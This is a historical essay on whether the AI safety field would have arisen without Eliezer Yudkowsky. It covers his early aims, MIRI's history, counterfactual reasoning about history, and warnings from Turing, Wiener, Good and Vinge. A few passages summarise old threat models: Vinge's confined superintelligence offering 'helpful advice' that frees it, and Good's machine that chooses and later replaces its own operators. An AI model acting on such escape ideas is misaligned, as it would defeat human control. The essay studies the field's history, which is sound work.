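# Would AI safety have emerged without Eliezer Yudkowsky?

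## Yudkowsky's part in the field, and the claim under test

AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing serious harm from AI systems, above all from systems that escape human control. It includes alignment, which is the study of how to make an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. AI companies, universities and governments now pay people to work on AI safety, but hardly anyone did in 2000. That year Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, co-founded a small nonprofit called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. People in and around AI safety often credit him with creating the field.

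Any answer to whether AI safety would have emerged without Yudkowsky, and when and in what form, has to start with what he did. Accounts of his role usually lump several achievements together. They also tend to leave out that he began by wanting to build a superhuman AI and did not worry about its values.

### The Singularity Institute and its change of aim

Yudkowsky, born in 1979, grew up in an Orthodox Jewish family in Chicago and left school after eighth grade because of chronic health problems, according to a profile in DT Next. He read science fiction, taught himself computer science and joined the Extropians, an online group of futurists. The New Statesman (2025) names a book by Ed Regis and the novelist Vernor Vinge as early sources for his ideas. Regis's book was about transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. Yudkowsky took the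 idea of the singularity, a future point at which machines overtake human intelligence, from Vinge. He also met Robin Hanson online, an economist who later published his essays.

In 1998 Yudkowsky published the first version of "Coding a Transhuman AI", a design for a mind smarter than any human. The essay attracted collaborators, and on 27 July 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute in Atlanta with Brian and Sabine Atkins, whom the institute later described as internet entrepreneurs.

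Accounts of the founding aim differ. MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the organisation's present name) writes in its own history that the goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) describes the mission as building safe advanced AI. The tax forms support the second description. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, they gave the purpose for 2000 to 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's word for an AI that acts for humanity's benefit. The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a tax return for 2000 is filed after the year has ended, by which time Yudkowsky's doubts had begun, and because on either account the founders meant to help create advanced AI.

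Yudkowsky describes those doubts in the essay *That Tiny Note of Discord*. In 1997, he writes, he believed that any superintelligence (an AI far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field) would automatically do what was right, and would understand what was right better than people do. He still thought so in 2000, but it occurred to him that some people, presumably including Brian Atkins, who was funding the Institute, might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life turned out to have no meaning. This seemed like a small gap in a complete theory. To fill it, he asked how a programmer would write a fallback morality into a machine, and for the first time he had to think about the problem in technical detail.

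The following year, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* set out the design features he thought a benevolent AI would need and how its psychology would probably differ from a human's. He still expected to build one. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he dates a second, harsher realisation to late 2002, when he admitted to himself that he was not ready and did not yet know how to build one.

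MIRI dates the whole shift to 2000–2003, but Burden et al. find it unclear when the Institute stopped trying to create or hasten advanced AI, and the details in Timelines support this. In 2003 the Institute cancelled Flare, a programming language intended to help create a superhuman AI. Yet its stated purpose from 2007 still included developing a "safe, stable and self-modifying" general AI, and in 2008 it gave a grant that helped start OpenCog, a project to build general AI software. The Institute took most of a decade to follow Yudkowsky, who changed his mind within about three years.

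By then Yudkowsky was spending much of his time writing about how to reason well. In April 2003 he had told a mailing list that the Institute needed "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to attract them with a book on the subject. He published the book as blog posts, written almost daily between 2006 and 2009, mostly on Hanson's site Overcoming Bias. In February 2009 he used the posts to start LessWrong, a discussion site whose readers and writers became known as the rationalist community. The Institute announced its new name, MIRI, on 30 January 2013 (Burden et al. give 2012) and turned from public outreach to mathematical research on AI. MIRI now argues that the only reasonable response to the danger is to stop AI development until someone has solved alignment, which is nearly the opposite of what it says it was founded to do.

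Much else was going on in those years, and the table sets the two histories side by side.

| Year | Yudkowsky and the Institute | Other people and organisations |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2001 | Yudkowsky and the Atkinses found the Singularity Institute; he publishes *Creating Friendly AI* | |
| 2005–2006 | The Institute moves to California; the investor Peter Thiel becomes a donor; the yearly Singularity Summit begins | The philosopher Nick Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford |
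| 2008–2009 | Yudkowsky finishes the main essays and starts LessWrong | Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argues that AI systems will tend to protect themselves and gather resources; Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig mention Friendly AI in the third edition of their AI textbook |
| 2010–2012 | The Institute begins to professionalise under Luke Muehlhauser | DeepMind opens in London; neural networks start to win at image recognition |
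| 2013–2014 | The Institute becomes MIRI and takes up mathematical research | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| 2015–2016 | | OpenAI opens; Russell starts a centre for AI safety at Berkeley; engineers at Google and OpenAI publish a list of concrete safety problems |
| 2021–2022 | Yudkowsky publishes *AGI Ruin* | Former OpenAI staff found Anthropic; OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 2023–2024 | MIRI moves much of its effort to public communication and policy | Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of neural networks, warn of human extinction; Oxford closes Bostrom's institute |
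| 2025–2026 | Yudkowsky and Nate Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*; LessWrong writers are still reassessing *AGI Ruin* in April 2026 | Bengio chairs the first International AI Safety Report |

### Five claims in one

To say that Yudkowsky created the field may mean any of the following:

- he had the ideas first;
- he gathered the people;
- he brought in the money;
- he set the research agenda;
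- he caused the field to exist when it did.

Each of these claims can be true or false independently of the others. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 about machines that design better machines and about keeping them under control, but no field followed, so having an idea early is not enough to create a field. A person could build a field entirely from other people's ideas. A founder may start a field whose members later drop his whole agenda. Even a person who supplied the ideas, recruits, money and agenda might have made little difference to when the field began, if somebody else would have done the same work two years later.

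MIRI claims less credit for the field's ideas than its admirers give it. It says it was "among the first" to see superintelligence as the century's most important event, and makes the narrower claim that it was "the first" organisation to advocate for and work on alignment as a technical problem. That distinction is sensible. Burden et al. recount that Vinge, building on Good, had raised the possible "physical extinction of the human race" in 1993. Neither Vinge nor Good left a research programme on how to give a machine suitable goals.

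The evidence that he drew people to the field is more direct. In its review of 2009, the Institute called LessWrong a key recruitment venue and reported that many participants in its visiting fellows programme had first heard of it there. It is harder to say how many of them would have found the subject another way.

The Institute's funding was small at first. Brian Atkins paid the early bills. Thiel matched $100,000 of donations over the winter of 2005–06, and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, with Edwin Evans, matched up to $125,000 five years later. Several larger donors first came across the Institute through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, a route a university department would not have had. Yudkowsky also introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel, who invested in the company. But a good part of the field's later money came through Holden Karnofsky, who had declined to recommend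 the Institute to donors. He was then at GiveWell, a charity evaluator with close ties to effective altruism, the movement to do the most good with given resources. He examined the Institute only because his own audience kept asking him to, and explained GiveWell's decision in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He later led Open Philanthropy, which became one of the field's largest funders.

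MIRI's short staff biography, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, credits his work in mathematical logic with shaping the research agenda of MIRI, which is only one organisation in the field. Burden et al. describe a field that was largely theoretical before 2014 and became increasingly experimental afterwards, once neural networks had shown what advanced AI might look like. Yudkowsky does not regard the result as his. In *AGI Ruin*, published in June 2022, he wrote that the field did not appear to be "remotely productive" on its most serious problems, and that most people in it had chosen problems on which they could appear to succeed. A founder might well say this of a field that had outgrown him, but it is evidence against the idea that he still sets its direction.

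That leaves cause and timing, which Yudkowsky addressed in 2013. Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* reports him saying that "civilization doesn't seem to be handling AI friendliness on its own" and that he did not expect this to change. This was a fair observation about 2013, but it is weak evidence about a world without him. By then the Institute had been active in the field for thirteen years, and anyone inclined to work on the problem could join it or leave the work to it.

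### The claim to have worked it out unprompted

*AGI Ruin* states the same view more strongly. The post lists 43 points on why AGI, an AI with general abilities at or above the human level, would by default kill everyone. Point 39 begins, "I figured this stuff out using the null string as input". A null string is a piece of text with no characters, so Yudkowsky means that nobody had to argue him into seeing the danger. He contrasts himself with people who waited for "somebody else to input a persuasive argument into them", and adds that he does not know how to train his ability in others.

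In point 41, he turns this into a complaint. Reading the list, he writes, cannot make anyone a core alignment researcher; that takes the ability to write it from scratch, unprompted. He adds that apparently nobody had done so, although he had put off writing it himself for about five years. Because he was still the one writing it, he concludes that "humanity still has only one gamepiece that can do that". If he is right that only one person can see the field's main difficulties, the field would have looked very different without him.

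"This stuff" refers to the difficulties on the list, so the claim is narrower than it is sometimes taken to be. Yudkowsky does not claim to have invented the idea that machines might surpass their makers, which he took from Vinge.

Even so, one reader replied under the post that the claim does not quite fit Yudkowsky's "Coming of Age" essays, the series that includes *That Tiny Note of Discord* and *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. I think the reader is right, because by his own account Yudkowsky held the wrong view for years. He reconsidered in 2000 when he thought about a particular man, his funder, who did not want to die. An online discussion of Vinge's work, organised by Hanson, also prompted him to start "Coding a Transhuman AI", because he thought another contributor, Max More, underestimated how unlike humans an AI would be. None of these people told him that alignment was a problem,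 so the claim holds if it means only that nobody persuaded him, but not if it means that he started from nothing. His own memory is also nearly the only evidence for the claim.

The complaint about the list met more resistance. One researcher named five further difficulties off the top of his head, including that nobody can verify a model's safety without access to the process that trained it. Another reader said the list had taught them little. A third thought several people could have written it but had judged that they had better things to do. A fourth, who until recently had been more pessimistic than Yudkowsky, had argued as early as 2004 against the Institute's plan to build a safe AI, and had compiled a somewhat similar list himself. Defenders answered that Yudkowsky wanted people to discover new difficulties without his guidance.

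In that form, the complaint is almost impossible to test on the people he was addressing. By 2022 most people working on alignment had read Yudkowsky or learned the subject from someone who had, so even a good list from one of them could not show that its author would have written it without his influence. Better evidence has to come from people who reached similar conclusions before they read his work, or with little contact with it.

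### When a field exists

One person thinking about a problem is not a field, and neither is a run of warnings spread over decades. AI safety counts here as an existing field once four things are in place together:

- Paid researchers. People at more than one organisation earn their living from the work.
- A shared vocabulary. Researchers who have never met use the same terms for the same problems.
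- Regular publication. Papers appear steadily, in places where outsiders can find, cite and criticise them.
- Dedicated funding. Donors, companies or governments set money aside for the subject, and the work would survive the loss of any one of them.

In 2001 the Singularity Institute fell well short of being a field. It had Yudkowsky working full time, one main patron, terms that few other people used, and its own website for publishing. Bostrom's institute, founded in 2005, became a second employer. In March 2012 the two were still the only major research institutes working largely on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. At that point the Singularity Institute had more peer-reviewed publications due in 2012 than it had produced in the previous eleven years combined. By MIRI's account, the word "alignment" came into use more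 than a decade after Yudkowsky took up the problem.

Burden et al. begin the modern period shortly after *Superintelligence*, when the book and the success of neural networks together drew in researchers and money. By 2016 there were safety researchers at universities and companies on both sides of the Atlantic, so it is reasonable to date the field to 2014 to 2016, some fifteen years after the Institute opened. To develop the field at about the same time, a world without Yudkowsky would need only paid researchers, common terms, steady publication and committed money by about 2015, not a substitute for him in 2000.

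## How to reason about history with one person removed

Whether a world without Yudkowsky would have had those four things by about 2015 is a counterfactual question, one about what would have happened if some past fact had been different. Nobody can settle it by comparing many cases, because AI safety began only once. Scholars of wars and revolutions often have the same problem. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, observed that researchers with few cases routinely test a suspected cause by imagining a case without it, although it was unclear how sound the practice was.

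Tetlock and Belkin (1996), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, proposed six tests for such arguments:

- Clarity. The argument specifies what changes and which outcome is in question. Here the change is that Yudkowsky never takes up AI, and the outcome is a field that meets the four conditions by about 2015.
- Logical consistency. The principles that lead from the change to the outcome fit with one another and with the change.
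- Minimal rewriting. The change alters as few well-established facts as possible.
- Consistency with theory. The principles agree with what scholars already know about how such events unfold.
- Consistency with statistics. They also agree with well-established statistical patterns.
- Projectability. The principles have other consequences, which somebody can check against the real world.

Logical inconsistencies in a counterfactual are easy to miss. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly in the nineteenth century without railroads, partly because Americans would have invented the internal combustion engine sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster replied that a theory of invention strong enough to predict the car fifty years early should also predict the railroad.

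Both sides of the argument about Yudkowsky can make Fogel's mistake. People who think demand for AI safety would soon have led someone else to take his place have to explain why nobody did the work between Good's 1965 paper and 2000. The opposite view, that our civilisation doesn't produce people who take the danger seriously, has to account for Yudkowsky, since he grew up in that civilisation and did take it seriously.

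In *Squeezing Water out of Stones*, a commentary on the six tests, Virmajoki (2020) argues that Elster's kind of objection can go too far. If a car hit a wall at 100 km/h, it makes sense to ask what would have happened at 40 km/h without explaining why the driver would have slowed down. Likewise, nobody has to explain why Yudkowsky would never have taken up AI. But a claim about who would have replaced him still needs a believable account of where replacements come from.

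### Changing as little as possible

The rule of minimal rewriting is to change as little of history as possible, which excludes stories in which Napoleon has missiles. For Yudkowsky, the rule allows a small change before 1998, when he published "Coding a Transhuman AI". For example, he might have missed the books that introduced him to transhumanism and the singularity, and become a novelist. Good's and Vinge's warnings would still be in print, computers would still get faster, and Bostrom would still be a philosopher.

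The conclusion also depends on how we imagine the person being removed. Virmajoki illustrates this with a breakfast where there is no oatmeal. If nobody went shopping, there is probably no bread either, but if the children finished the oatmeal, there is bread to eat instead. Similarly, if we remove Yudkowsky by supposing that nobody in the 1990s discussed superhuman machines, we also remove the people who might have replaced him.

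It helps to separate two scenarios. In the narrow one, Yudkowsky never takes up AI, and everyone else can act differently as a result, including by doing the work he would have done. In the wide one, the whole early movement is missing, including Bostrom and the academics who were worried about AI, as in a fictional timeline by David Manheim.

The answer can differ between the two scenarios. In the narrow one, Bostrom can still found an institute at Oxford in 2005, and the Singularity Institute's actual donors still have their money and may look for something similar to support. In the wide one, a field has to grow out of problems that AI developers meet in their own work, so it would probably start later. Everyone available in the wide scenario is also available in the narrow one, so if a field would have emerged without the whole movement, it would almost certainly have emerged without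 Yudkowsky. But if no field would have emerged in the wide scenario, this might be because Bostrom was missing, and we would learn little about Yudkowsky.

The narrow scenario is the right one for judging one man's effect. The wide scenario is useful for judging how much the early movement as a whole contributed to the field. It breaks the rule of minimal rewriting, but Virmajoki argues that the rule is not universal and that a far-fetched change can still reveal a cause. However, it is harder to find real cases to compare with such a scenario.

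Other people may also react to the change. Virmajoki points out that on the western front in the First World War, each side countered the other's offensives, so the lines hardly moved. An unanswered offensive would have had a different result. Likewise, someone who removes everything Yudkowsky did from history but keeps everyone else's actions the same will overestimate his influence.

### Discoveries that more than one person made

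Scientists often make the same discovery independently, which is one reason to expect that someone else would have done a missing person's work. The sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. According to Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. The list includes the calculus (Newton and Leibniz), the prediction of Neptune (Adams and Leverrier), the telephone (Bell and Gray) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). At least six men claimed to have come up with the idea of running trains on electricity independently. Ogburn and Thomas asked whether electric trains weren't inevitable once railroads and electric motors existed.

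The sociologist Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, noted that many people had hit upon the idea separately, among them Macaulay, Engels and Einstein. According to the essay *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he had earlier suggested that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", including those that only one person seems to have made. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish. Many of Cavendish's discoveries were unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again. This is close to removing one person from history, since for those discoveries Cavendish might as well not have existed. Merton still thought that genius mattered. He called a scientist of genius the "functional equivalent of a considerable array of other scientists", which suggests that losing such a scientist would delay science more often than stop it.

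A serious objection to drawing conclusions from such lists is that they select for successes. If a discovery never happened because the one person who would have made it chose another career, Ogburn and Thomas had nothing to find. They also did not count the discoveries that only one person made, so their 148 cases show that replacement is common in science, but not what share of discoveries would have happened anyway. *Multiple Discovery* (2026) reports a similar complaint from critics, that the theory does not account for discoveries made only once. But a single discoverer does not prove that nobody else could have done it, because nobody has a reason to invent something again once it is widely known.

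They are also a poor guide to timing. Ogburn and Thomas counted Mendel's work on heredity (1865) together with its rediscovery by three botanists in 1900, and Pascal's 1639 theorem about hexagons together with Maclaurin's discovery of it some eighty years later. A gap of 35 years may not matter much to a theory of scientific progress, but it matters a great deal here, because an equivalent of the Singularity Institute founded 35 years late would not have opened until 2035.

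Merton thought discoveries become "virtually inevitable" only when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and a fair number of investigators are paying attention to the problem. In 2000, hardly anyone was paying attention to the control of advanced AI, and much of the credit Yudkowsky gets is for drawing attention to it. His supporters can therefore accept Merton's theory and still think he was essential. But Merton added that social needs or developments within a science can draw attention to a problem. The success of neural networks after 2012 was such a development and might have drawn researchers to AI safety without Yudkowsky's help.

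### What happens when a leading scientist dies

A better way to study replacement is to choose people who left a field and check whether anyone took their place. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) did this for academic life scientists in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* Of the 12,935 leading researchers in their sample, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61.

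They then used software that compares the subject matter of papers to find the narrow subfields in which each scientist had worked, 3,076 in all. For comparison, they used 31,142 subfields of scientists who were still alive, matched on factors such as the scientist's age and the number of citations of a key paper. They measured how publication changed after each death, then subtracted the change in the comparison group over the same period to remove trends that affected both groups.

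After a scientist died, their former collaborators published 20.7% less in the subfield than they otherwise would have. People who had never worked with the scientist published 8.6% more. This increase kept growing, and after five years it offset the whole loss. Total output rose by about 5%, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The results also held for sudden deaths, which matters because a scientist who expects to die might choose a successor.

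Most of the additional authors came from outside the subfield, so the star's established rivals did not take over. These newcomers worked on the subfield's main questions but used more recent ideas, and the growth in papers came from those that cited nothing published within the subfield. Growth was strongest among papers that later proved influential, with the number in the top 1% by citations rising by about 38%.

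Azoulay and colleagues doubt that the stars deliberately kept people out. Shortly before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on government grant panels, and another three edited journals. The increase was largest where the dead scientist had been most eminent, which suggests that outsiders had not wanted to compete with a dominant figure. There is some evidence that fewer outsiders entered fields where the star's collaborators still had influence over grants and journals.

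This somewhat supports the idea that Yudkowsky's presence hid possible replacements. People who might have started their own work on AI safety may have left it to him, or avoided a subject so closely linked with him. It also suggests that replacements would have brought different ideas and methods.

But losing a leader is different from never having a founder. The life scientists left behind subfields that outsiders could enter, with grants, journals and trained researchers already in place. In 2000 AI safety had almost none of these. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to other sciences, and add that a dominant figure may help a new field by giving it shared assumptions and methods. They also found that the newcomers did not publish more overall, which implies the newcomers had moved from other topics. Anyone who replaced Yudkowsky would likewise have had to give up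 other work.

### Biology without Darwin

In *Darwin Deleted*, the historian Bowler (2013) applies this kind of reasoning to Charles Darwin. He imagines that a wave washed the young Darwin off the deck of HMS *Beagle* in December 1832. The change is suitably small, since nobody at the time could have known that one naturalist's death would matter to science.

Ogburn and Thomas had counted natural selection as a discovery made twice, because both Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace thought of it. But Bowler argues that having the same idea didn't mean Wallace could have taken Darwin's place. Wallace arrived at his theory only in 1858, so a comparable book by him would have appeared years after *On the Origin of Species* (1859). His version of the theory also differed from Darwin's, as did his views on what it implied. And Darwin's unusual combination of interests let him see connections that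 others missed.

In Bowler's alternative history, scientists still come to accept evolution in the late nineteenth century, but they explain it by theories other than natural selection. Most biologists learn of natural selection only in the early twentieth century, after genetics has weakened those theories. They then add it to a biology that is mainly about how organisms develop. Science ends up with roughly the same theories, but puts them together in a different order, so people think about them differently.

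Bowler's story is believable because real biologists held those other theories and for a time thought them better than Darwin's. Mason Dentinger (2014) writes in *Evolving Without Darwin* that Bowler imagines them gaining more scientific and cultural power in a world without the theory of natural selection.

New Scientist's reviewer concluded from the book that Darwin mattered mostly for timing, and that he may have delayed the acceptance of evolution because his own book shocked and divided people. A founder can slow a field down as well as speed it up, so we can't assume that every year Yudkowsky spent on AI safety advanced the field.

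Bowler says openly that he hopes to show that natural selection did not inspire social Darwinism, the use of evolution to justify harsh social policies, and a historian who wants a particular result may find it too easily. Times Higher Education's review of *Darwin Deleted* criticizes his approach for sometimes leaving out the wider context. Tetlock and Belkin worried more generally that each school of thought could produce counterfactuals to support its own views. Admirers of Yudkowsky can imagine a world that ignores AI risk without him, and his critics can imagine one where sensible professors take up the subject. The best protection is Bowler's method of relying on real people and what they wrote at the time.

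The Darwin case also shows that the question may need more than one answer. Concern about AI could have become a field when it did, even if some of Yudkowsky's ideas had arrived decades later or never.

### Why independence decides the answer

AI safety had several possible founders, so the chance that it would have emerged depends on all of them together. Suppose five people each have a 30% chance of starting a field by a given date, and one person's success or failure doesn't affect the others' chances. Each has a 70% chance of failing, so the chance that all five fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 83%.

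Now suppose that all five got their interest in AI safety from the same source, and that they succeed or fail together. The chance that a field emerges falls to 30%, the same as if only one of them had tried. Removing the source may also lower each person's chance of success. The table gives examples with invented numbers.

| Assumption | Chance that at least one person starts a field |
|---|---|
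| Five independent people, 30% each | 83% |
| Five people who succeed or fail together, 30% | 30% |
| The shared source disappears, and each person's chance falls to 5%, independently | 23% |
| Two people keep their 30%, while three who relied on the source fall to 5%, all independently | 58% |
| Three of the five are missing altogether, and the other two keep their 30%, independently | 51% |

The last row resembles the wide scenario. The three rows from 23% to 58% start from the same five people but differ in how many of them remain and how much they depended on someone else. So a long list of distinguished people who worried about AI is weak evidence that the field would have emerged without Yudkowsky, unless several of them came to worry without his influence.

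People can also succeed or fail together for reasons unrelated to Yudkowsky, such as progress in AI. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI advances strikingly by the given date. If it does, each of the five has a 60% chance of starting a field, and if it does not, none of them has any chance. Each person's overall chance is still 30%, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now only about 49%. However, AI did advance strikingly, and under the rule of minimal rewriting we keep that fact, which raises the chance to 99%. This reasoning works only if AI would have advanced at much the same pace without Yudkowsky, which is open to doubt because he introduced DeepMind's founders to an early investor.

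It is much easier to argue that AI safety would have emerged eventually than that it would have emerged as early as it did. If each of five independent people has a 30% chance of starting the field by 2015, and those who fail have another 30% chance in the following fifteen years, the chance that the field exists rises from about 83% by 2015 to about 97% by 2030.

### Four questions for each route

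To judge how independent the possible founders were, and what they could have done alone, the same four questions apply to each of them:

1. What had they said about the dangers of AI before they had any contact with Yudkowsky or his work?
2. What contact did they have with him?
3. What would have followed without that contact, and when?
4. What kind of field would it have made?

Dated papers, letters and talks are the best evidence on the first question, because people often misremember where they got an idea. Contact includes reading Yudkowsky's essays, meeting him, and hiring people from his circle or taking money from it. It can also be indirect, such as reading a book by someone who had learned from him.

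To judge how much a researcher depended on Yudkowsky, it helps to look at whether, after contact with him, the researcher began to treat the danger of AI as more serious, moved to different problems, or started to spend money and time on it. Contact alone doesn't prove dependence, because a researcher who was already worried about AI may have taken only a phrase or an example from Yudkowsky, and Yudkowsky may have learned something in return. Academics may also fail to cite blog posts and conversations that influenced them, so a researcher who never cites Yudkowsky may still have depended on him.

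The third question is whether someone would have turned the concern into a field that met the four conditions by about 2015. A warning alone would not be enough. The fourth question is who would have joined, which problems they would have worked on, and what they would have thought AI safety was for.

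## Early warnings that led to no research field

The first people to warn about intelligent machines did so independently of Yudkowsky. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good had made their main arguments by 1970, nine years before he was born. Vernor Vinge and the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni published their warnings when he was a teenager. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published his in April 2000, three months before the Singularity Institute opened. But no research field followed from any of these warnings. Either there was nobody to organise the work, or AI was still too weak for other people to care.

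### What the warnings contained

Turing warned about thinking machines in two talks in 1951. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes one, in which he imagined people keeping the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", and thought we should feel humbled even if this worked. The other appears in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), Luke Muehlhauser's timeline of early ideas, written when he ran the Singularity Institute. In that talk, Turing expected machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" soon after they began to think, and eventually to take control. He did not explain why they would take control, and he proposed no research on preventing it.

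Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), went much further. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he rejected the common belief that a machine can produce only what someone put into it, citing an IBM checkers program that could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of training. He wrote that a bottle factory programmed for maximum output might bankrupt its owner by making more bottles than could be sold. A machine that had learned from war games when to launch missiles might win on points but destroy the country it served, if the rules of the game did not match what the country wanted.

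Wiener warned that turning the machine off might not help, because it could act faster than people could understand what it was doing. Its makers therefore had to be sure, before starting it, that its goal was the one they truly wanted and not "a colorful imitation of it". He also doubted that a machine could be both completely intelligent and completely obedient, and compared an intelligent machine to a clever Greek slave who ends up directing his Roman master.

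This is close to a modern statement of the alignment problem, but it doesn't discuss machines that improve themselves, and Wiener gave no method for choosing or checking a machine's purpose. He asked that human understanding of machines keep pace with their performance. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he said the danger was essentially "intellectual laziness". That gave people a reason to think harder, but it was hardly a research programme.

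Wiener's warning was well publicized, so obscurity does not explain why it led to no research field. It appeared in *Science*, and Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a newspaper headline from the period, "Machines That Think Held Evil". *Fortune* ran a long feature on the subject, Burck's *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964).

Experts did notice, but Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program and was best placed to judge, disagreed. He replied in *Science* that "A machine is not a genie". In the passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he argued that a machine's apparent intentions are those of its programmer, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these". With the second phrase he conceded much of Wiener's point, since Wiener's bottle factory causes harm by following its owner's instruction too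 well. Samuel did not change his mind, and in draft comments on Wiener's work (Samuel, 1981) he called the later warnings an "almost paranoid obsession" and the fears behind them largely unjustified.

Good added the idea of self-improvement. In 1959, according to lukeprog, he wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, leading to an "explosion" that could end in utopia or in human extermination. He thought the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". But he did not make safety his main subject. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and much of the paper is about a theory of how the brain works.

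Good came closest to proposing a field in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), where he suggested starting an association to deal with the dangers of ultraintelligent machines. He hoped people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980. He also warned that an off switch might fail because the machine could recommend its own operators, pick well-paid older men who did not fear for their jobs, and later replace them with robots. He concluded that people had to watch the machine's "motivation". Nobody started the association on his suggestion. Apparently no article cited the paper for its treatment of superintelligence until 2012, when researchers at the Singularity Institute did.

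In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) built on Good and argued that locking up a superintelligence would not work. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Over what felt to the prisoner like years, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free.

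Weld and Etzioni's paper "The First Law of Robotics", subtitled "a call to arms", concerned software agents that carry out a user's instructions. An agent told to free up disk space, for example, might delete irreplaceable files. They showed how a planning program could take account of constraints, such as conditions it must not disturb or must restore afterwards, and asked how to define harm in terms a computer could use. This was technical safety research by established academics, six years before the Singularity Institute was founded, but it did not deal with machines that outsmart their users.

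In his *Wired* essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", Joy warned about intelligent robots along with genetic engineering and nanotechnology. He feared technologies that could copy themselves, and he wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous work.

| | Wrong objectives | Runaway self-improvement | Loss of control | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1951 | No | Hinted at | Yes | None |
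| Wiener, 1960 | Yes | No | Yes | Understand machines as fast as they improve |
| Good, 1959–70 | Briefly | Yes | Yes | An association to study the dangers |
| Vinge, 1993 | Briefly | Yes | Yes | Closer collaboration between people and computers |
| Weld and Etzioni, 1994 | Yes | No | Only as harmful side effects | Constraints on what software agents may do |
| Joy, 2000 | No | Self-copying, mainly | Yes | Give up the research |

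These warnings lack two later ideas. The first is a general argument that machines with very different goals would all tend to protect themselves and gather resources. The nearest precedent in lukeprog's timeline is a novel, Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), about a program that does both and fakes its own death to gain time. The second is a detailed account of how to give a superhuman machine suitable goals.

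Muehlhauser concluded that the ideas had developed over decades as people passed them on, rather than coming from "a Few Great Men". He hoped that the history would reduce "unwarranted hero worship". Since he was running the institute Yudkowsky had founded, he had little to gain from playing down Yudkowsky's originality. He also reported finding no good idea in the old literature that he had not met elsewhere. Later writers had evidently repeated some of Good's arguments without knowing his 1970 paper, much as scientists repeated Cavendish's unpublished discoveries.

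### Machine ethics

Academics built one small field close to AI safety, machine ethics, without the Institute. In 2005 Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, helped organise a symposium on the subject for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main scientific society for AI. *Moral Machines*, a 2009 book by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, compared programming moral principles into a machine with letting it learn moral behaviour from experience.

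Machine ethics had researchers, meetings and terms such as "artificial moral agent". Its researchers mostly studied which moral principles a machine should follow and how it could apply them to a case, such as a patient who refuses treatment. They could do this with the limited systems of the time, and had less reason to ask how people would keep control of a machine that could outwit them. The field could therefore have grown a good deal without becoming AI safety.

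Machine ethicists also had little influence on the rest of the profession. Wallach and Allen (2009) noted in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that no member of the machine ethics community attended when AAAI gathered leading researchers to discuss the long-term future of AI.

### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, convened that group as AAAI's president and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's published membership list has 25 names, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Tom Mitchell and Oren Etzioni, co-author of the 1994 call to arms. The members talked by email and phone for several months and met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the risks of genetic engineering in 1975.

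The panel was largely a reaction to talk of a singularity. "Sooner or later we would have to make some sort of statement", Horvitz said in the New York Times article *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), given "the rising voice of the technorati" and of people worried about intelligent machines. He compared their ideas to the Rapture, the belief that Christ will carry the faithful up to heaven. The panel's interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), says that some members saw a sense of urgency among non-experts, and gives as an example *The Singularity Is Near*, a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil that was about to become a film.

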